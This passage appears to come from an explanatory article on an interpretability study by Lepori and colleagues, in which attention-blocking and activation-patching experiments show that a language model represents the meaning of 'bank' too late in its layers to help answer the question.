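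Lepori and colleagues tested this by blocking attention to the random sentences in five layers at a time. Blocking it in early layers raised accuracy, but blocking it after about layer 20, roughly halfway through the model, made no difference. They also took the vector for "bank" from a late layer and inserted it into an earlier layer of the same prompt. This corrected many answers, while adding random noise to the vector corrected few. They counted a success if any combination of layers worked, which inflates the method's success rate, but the noise test also had many attempts. In the prompts that this corrected, the model had represented the right meaning of "bank", but in layers too late to affect the processing of the question's tokens.
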